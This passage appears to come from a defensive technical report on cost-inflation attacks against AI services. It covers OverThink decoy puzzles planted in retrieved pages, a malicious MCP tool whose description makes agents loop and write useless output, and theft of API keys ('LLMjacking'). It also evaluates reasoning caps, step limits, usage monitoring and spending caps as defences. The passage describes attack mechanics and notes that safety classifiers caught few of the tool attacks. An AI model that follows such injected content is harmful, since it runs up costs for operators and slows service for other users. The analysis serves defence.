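These accuracy figures are weak evidence. All are multiples of ten per cent, which suggests about ten puzzles in each condition, and accuracy without a defence rose from 60% to 100% when the decoy was added, which is hard to explain except by chance. Kumar and colleagues also don't report how either defence affects clean documents. Nearly all the documents a service reads are clean, so that effect matters most to an operator deciding whether to filter everything. The tests do show that operators can't rely on any of these defences to stop the attack without damaging the answers.

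A decoy can also be a set of contradictions instead of a separate puzzle. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants contradictions in a document collection to lengthen reasoning. A relevance filter would probably keep the contradictory statements because they are about what the user asked.

### Reasoning budgets

An operator could instead decide in advance how much reasoning a task deserves, most simply by using the effort setting that providers offer. In a small test on five FreshQA questions, the attack raised o1's reasoning from 345 to 4,940 tokens at low effort and from 806 to 10,176 at high effort. Choosing low effort roughly halved the number of reasoning tokens used under attack, but that was still about 14 times the number used at low effort without the attack.

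Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a token count. Older Claude models also accept a separate thinking budget, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as a target and the output cap as the only hard limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer accepts a thinking budget, according to Anthropic. Operators who need a firm budget on these models therefore have to set an output cap for each kind of task.

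On normal SQuAD questions, o1 averaged 162 reasoning tokens with a standard deviation of 95. A cap of 1,000 is almost nine standard deviations above that average, so it should rarely interrupt a normal answer, and it would limit the attack to about six times the normal token count instead of 46 times. Token counts vary more on FreshQA, which would need a cap of perhaps 3,000, but that would still limit the attack to about five times the normal count. When a response hits the cap, the application could retry once without the fetched page, which would give the user an answer, though possibly an outdated one. Nobody has tested a cap with this kind of retry against OverThink.

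Choosing the budget is harder when the difficulty lies in the document. Kumar and colleagues propose estimating the budget from the user's question alone, because an attacker who controls the page could also make the task look difficult. That would suit factual questions, but a request to fix a bug gives almost no indication of how hard the bug is, so an estimate that ignores the repository will often be wrong. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) proposes per-user token limits that rise and fall with estimated complexity, which raises the same estimation problem. Neither proposal has been tested, and the second would still count the tokens used in an attack against the victim's limit.

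Other proposals would stop the model partway through its reasoning. *Inducing Overthink* suggests ending the reasoning once it has converged or begun to repeat itself, and *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) develops a classifier that detects excessive reflection and looping as they happen from the model's internal attention patterns. Both may miss a decoy, because a model solving a real problem makes steady progress. Checking whether the reasoning still concerns the user's question suits this attack better. Kumar and colleagues propose such monitoring but leave it for future work. Only the provider, or an operator running its own model, can read the raw reasoning to do this.

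### Comparison with a task's usual token use

An outside operator can still compare each response's reasoning tokens with the usual number for that task. With o1 on FreshQA, an alarm set at 3,000 tokens would be more than four standard deviations above the normal average and more than four below the average under attack, so it would raise few false alarms and miss few attacks. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 are harder to detect. The same alarm would miss nearly half of its poisoned answers, because they averaged 3,187 tokens and varied widely.

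Grouping the counts by page instead of by user should help, because the decoy stays on the page while the users change. The average of ten answers varies only about a third as much as a single answer. For DeepSeek-R1, an alarm set at an average of 1,500 tokens would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the normal average and more than 2.5 below the average under attack. This assumes clean pages need similar amounts of reasoning, so a page of difficult technical material would need its own baseline.

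The comparison cannot prevent the first few poisoned answers. Anthropic reports the number of reasoning tokens only at the end of a response, so the operator still needs a cap or a timeout to stop one in progress. But if the operator stops using the page after ten poisoned answers in the Mars example, the extra reasoning costs about $1.54, compared with $1,536 for 10,000 readings. An attacker could respond by spreading decoys over thousands of rarely read pages, each used in fewer than ten answers. The operator would then have to group pages by website or author, which could exclude many clean ones.

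## Tool chains and stolen keys, tested against spending caps

An output cap limits what one call can cost, but an agent makes many calls for one task. The model generates a request for a tool, such as a search or a currency converter. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. Each pass is a new call, and the cap applies to each call separately. An agent that makes *n* calls with a cap of *M* tokens per call can generate up to *nM* tokens, and the cap does not limit *n*.

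Input can grow even faster because each call resends the history, as in a long conversation. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history and the service caches nothing, the total input is 55,000 tokens after 10 steps and 5.05 million after 100. At the illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the cost rises from 17 cents to $15.15, although no call has more than 100,000 input tokens. If the service cached the history and charged a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the 100 steps would cost about $1.79.

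### A malicious tool in the loop

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this loop while the user still gets a correct answer. The attacker must control a tool connected to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. Changing only the text that the tool shows the model is enough to get the model to call the tool several times, writing a long, useless passage each time, before the tool returns its real result. The attack works only if the agent chooses that tool.

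The researchers tested six models on 464 questions from two public test sets, ToolBench and BFCL. Each question needed one tool. The table shows average output tokens per question on BFCL. The last column gives the share of questions on which the attack worked and the model also completed the task.

| Model | Output, normal | Output, attacked | Tasks completed, normal | Attack worked and task completed |
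|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 (658×) | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 (436×) | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 (395×) | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 (174×) | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 (95×) | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 770 | 67,585 (88×) | 98.5% | 82.7% |

The 658-fold increase is due in large part to Mistral Large's very short normal output. At $15 per million output tokens, the attacked tasks in the table cost between 86 cents and $1.35 each. Zhou and colleagues count only output, but the model also processes its earlier output again as input. They gave a comparison attack six tool calls to match their own. If Mistral Large's output were spread evenly over six calls, the model would process about 200,000 tokens of earlier output again before answering, which would add 60 cents at $3 per million.

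The output cap was 16,384 tokens per call, so six calls could produce at most 98,304. Every model's average stayed below that total. Decoy problems like those in OverThink, repeated over six calls, never averaged more than 15,426 tokens.

The attack also slowed other users' work, which lost between about a third and two-thirds of its speed on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. All the tests ran in a simulator with dummy tool results, so agents in commercial products may behave differently.

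A filter for unnatural text missed the attack because the attack's wording resembled ordinary tool descriptions. The researchers also asked the model to watch for suspicious behaviour and applied two safety classifiers to the whole run, but each of these methods flagged less than 3% of attacks.

The researchers then tried limits on tokens and tool calls for the whole session. They conclude that these limits bound the cost but do not reliably stop the attack, which uses up whatever the limit allows. That conclusion is harsh, since the limits are meant to control cost. Under a session cap of 10,000 output tokens, Mistral Large could write at most 15 cents' worth of output, compared with 86 cents' worth without the cap, even if the researchers still counted the attack as a success.

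### Limits on steps, recursion and cost per task

The circuit breakers that OWASP added to its advice in 2026 can limit several quantities, including the number of model calls in a task, which is called a step limit. With a limit of 25 steps and a cap of 16,384 output tokens on each, a task can still produce 409,600 output tokens, which cost $6.14. The malicious tool needed only about six calls, so a limit of 25 would never interrupt it. A job that normally needs one lookup could use a limit of three, which would interrupt the tool.

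A recursion limit matters when agents can start other agents. If each agent starts three more, there are 13 agents in total at two levels below the first and 364 at five levels. With 25 steps per agent and one call per step, the 13 agents make 325 calls and the 364 make 9,100. A depth limit doesn't stop one agent from starting hundreds of others directly, so the application also needs a limit on the total steps taken by all agents.

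A limit on total cost per task covers every route, but it has to be high enough to allow legitimate tasks. In the example where each step adds 1,000 tokens, a $2 limit stops the agent after 36 steps from input costs alone. The attack on Mistral Large would stay under that limit, at about $1.46 including rereading.

The limits would interrupt long, legitimate tasks first. An agent that reads 40 files before fixing a bug exceeds a 25-step limit. One that takes 60 steps to revise a program and rerun its tests would need $5.49 of input, so the $2 limit would stop it partway. A limit on the number of agents would stop a review that assigns each of 300 contracts to a separate agent. Zhou and colleagues can't show how often this would happen, because their tasks were all short.

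Stopping a task outright also wastes the money already spent on it. An application can instead save the work and ask the user to approve more spending, though an agent running overnight may have nobody to ask. Zhou and colleagues recommend spotting attacks by comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern, and an operator can do the same for decoy problems. The operator can also approve each tool's text in advance and block any changes, which stops the attack unless the approved text was already malicious.

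None of these limits caps the number of tasks, so ten thousand attacked tasks at $1.46 each would cost $14,600. Only a cap on total spending would prevent that.

### What a stolen key can cost

A thief who has a company's API key can send requests at the company's expense. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its threat researchers and its security business Mandiant, describes a trade in such access. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Some thieves found keys in public code repositories, and others stole cloud credentials that let them create new keys.

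Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that one reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company bore almost $1 million in costs. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, a little over 1,000 a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 allows about four times that rate, at 4,000 a minute. Business Standard (2026) describes an attacker who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, and a request limit would do more against a burst like that.

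Sugue reports the million dollars and the 500,000 calls separately, so they may concern different victims. If they concern the same victim, that victim lost about $125,000 an hour, or $2 a call. Two dollars would buy 133,000 output tokens at the illustrative price, a lot for one call, so the hourly figure is best treated as a severe case. The table compares it with a loss of $100,000 a day.

| | At $100,000 a day | At $125,000 an hour |
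|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a $1,000 cap | 14 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Extra cost if counting runs 10 minutes late | $694 | $20,833 |
| Cost of 8 hours without a cap | $33,333 | $1 million |

An alert doesn't stop the spending until someone reads it, finds the stolen key and revokes it. If that takes 15 minutes at the faster rate, the loss is $31,250. Google Cloud sends warnings at 50%, 80% and 100% of a capped budget. On a $1,000 budget, the thief would get from the first threshold to the last in 14 seconds.

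Billing data can also arrive late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, typically updates budget information every 8 to 12 hours, so a theft that starts just after one update could cost $33,333 to $50,000 before the next, even at the slower rate. A separate AWS service detects unusual spending, and it now also covers other companies' models on Bedrock, the AWS platform for renting models (AWS, 2026). It breaks the cost down by account and region, which helps in tracing a theft, but it also only sends an alert.

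### Which limits stop work

Providers use similar names for controls that work differently. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google's *Billing* and Mistral's *Usage limits* describe caps that make requests fail. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a cap for each developer in a company.

| Control | What happens at the limit | How late it acts |
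|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notice | Does not stop work |
| OpenAI hard limit, for an organisation or project | Requests fail | Not instant; spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Gemini API project cap | Requests fail | Up to about 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud cap, for one service in one project | New requests fail | Not instant; requests in progress finish |
| Mistral workspace cap | Requests fail | Delay not stated |
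| Anthropic gateway cap, for each developer | The next request fails | Checked on every request |
| AWS budget alert | Sends a notice | Does not stop work; data typically 8–12 hours apart |

According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, users must pay for any overrun during the ten-minute delay. A rate limit keeps the overrun small. If the limit is 400,000 output tokens a minute, and those tokens cost $6, the delay adds at most $60 for output.

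The effect of a limit can also change over time. Willison (2024) welcomed OpenAI's new project caps, which rejected requests over the limit, because they made it possible to publish a demonstration without risking bankruptcy. A customer later reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that support staff had confirmed the limits had become only notifications. OpenAI now offers hard limits again, but customers have to turn on enforcement as well as enter an amount.

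Even an enforced cap may not cover the services a thief uses. Sugue reports that several victims had never activated the model services that the attackers used, so they had little reason to set a cap on them. Google's Gemini API has preset account caps that apply even if the customer sets none. They range from $250 a month on the lowest paid tier to $100,000 or more on the highest, but are not available to customers who pay by invoice. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's finding that thieves also rent graphics processors on victims' accounts. When a cap takes effect, Google Cloud keeps charging for machines that are already running.

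### Using a cap to cause an outage

The main objection to a hard cap is that an attacker can shut down the service, possibly until the next month, by spending its budget. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt live services. A counting error could also shut a service down. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user of Google's forum reported that a project had been blocked for 15 hours with less than half of its cap spent.

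Raising or removing the cap keeps the service running, but the company may not be able to pay the bill. The danger also depends on the attacker's aim. A cap stops someone reselling stolen access, who needs the account to keep working, but it gives a saboteur the outage they want. A shop can usually manage without its chatbot for a day, whereas a hospital that relies on a model may prefer a high cap and staff who can respond at any hour.

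Separate caps for each user, key and project reduce the conflict. If a thief steals a testing project's key, that project's cap stops the thief and the public service continues. Daily caps also help, because an attacker can use up only one day's allowance and service returns the next day. Anthropic offers daily, weekly and monthly caps for each developer, while Google Cloud offers only monthly caps.

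The separate caps have to fit within the account's total, with room for spending that is counted late. Suppose a Gemini API account has a total cap of $2,000, with $1,500 for the public service and $400 for testing. A thief spending $100,000 a day with the testing key reaches the $400 cap in about six minutes and spends another $694 if the cap takes effect ten minutes late. If the public service later spends more than about $900, the account reaches its total cap and Google suspends every project on it. If a rate limit held the thief to $6 a minute, the overrun would be $60 and the public service could still spend its full $1,500.

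Not every provider offers caps at every level. Gemini API keys have no billing settings of their own, so a company that wants to cap one key has to put it in a separate project. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for AWS customers, explains that AWS has no built-in per-user cap. Its workaround withdraws a user's permission using either exact billing data, which arrives about an hour late, or request logs, which allow it to act in near real time. A company that runs a public chatbot still has to set caps for its own users.

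Caps on individual keys also fail if the thief can create more keys. One attacker created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page, a method Google's researchers call "burn and rotate". A project cap would still work because it covers the combined use of all the project's keys, unless the stolen credentials also let the thief create projects or lift caps. Few accounts should therefore have permission to do either.

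A company needs to revoke stolen credentials before it lifts a cap to end an outage. A Google Cloud cap lifted by hand does not take effect again that month unless the company also raises the amount.
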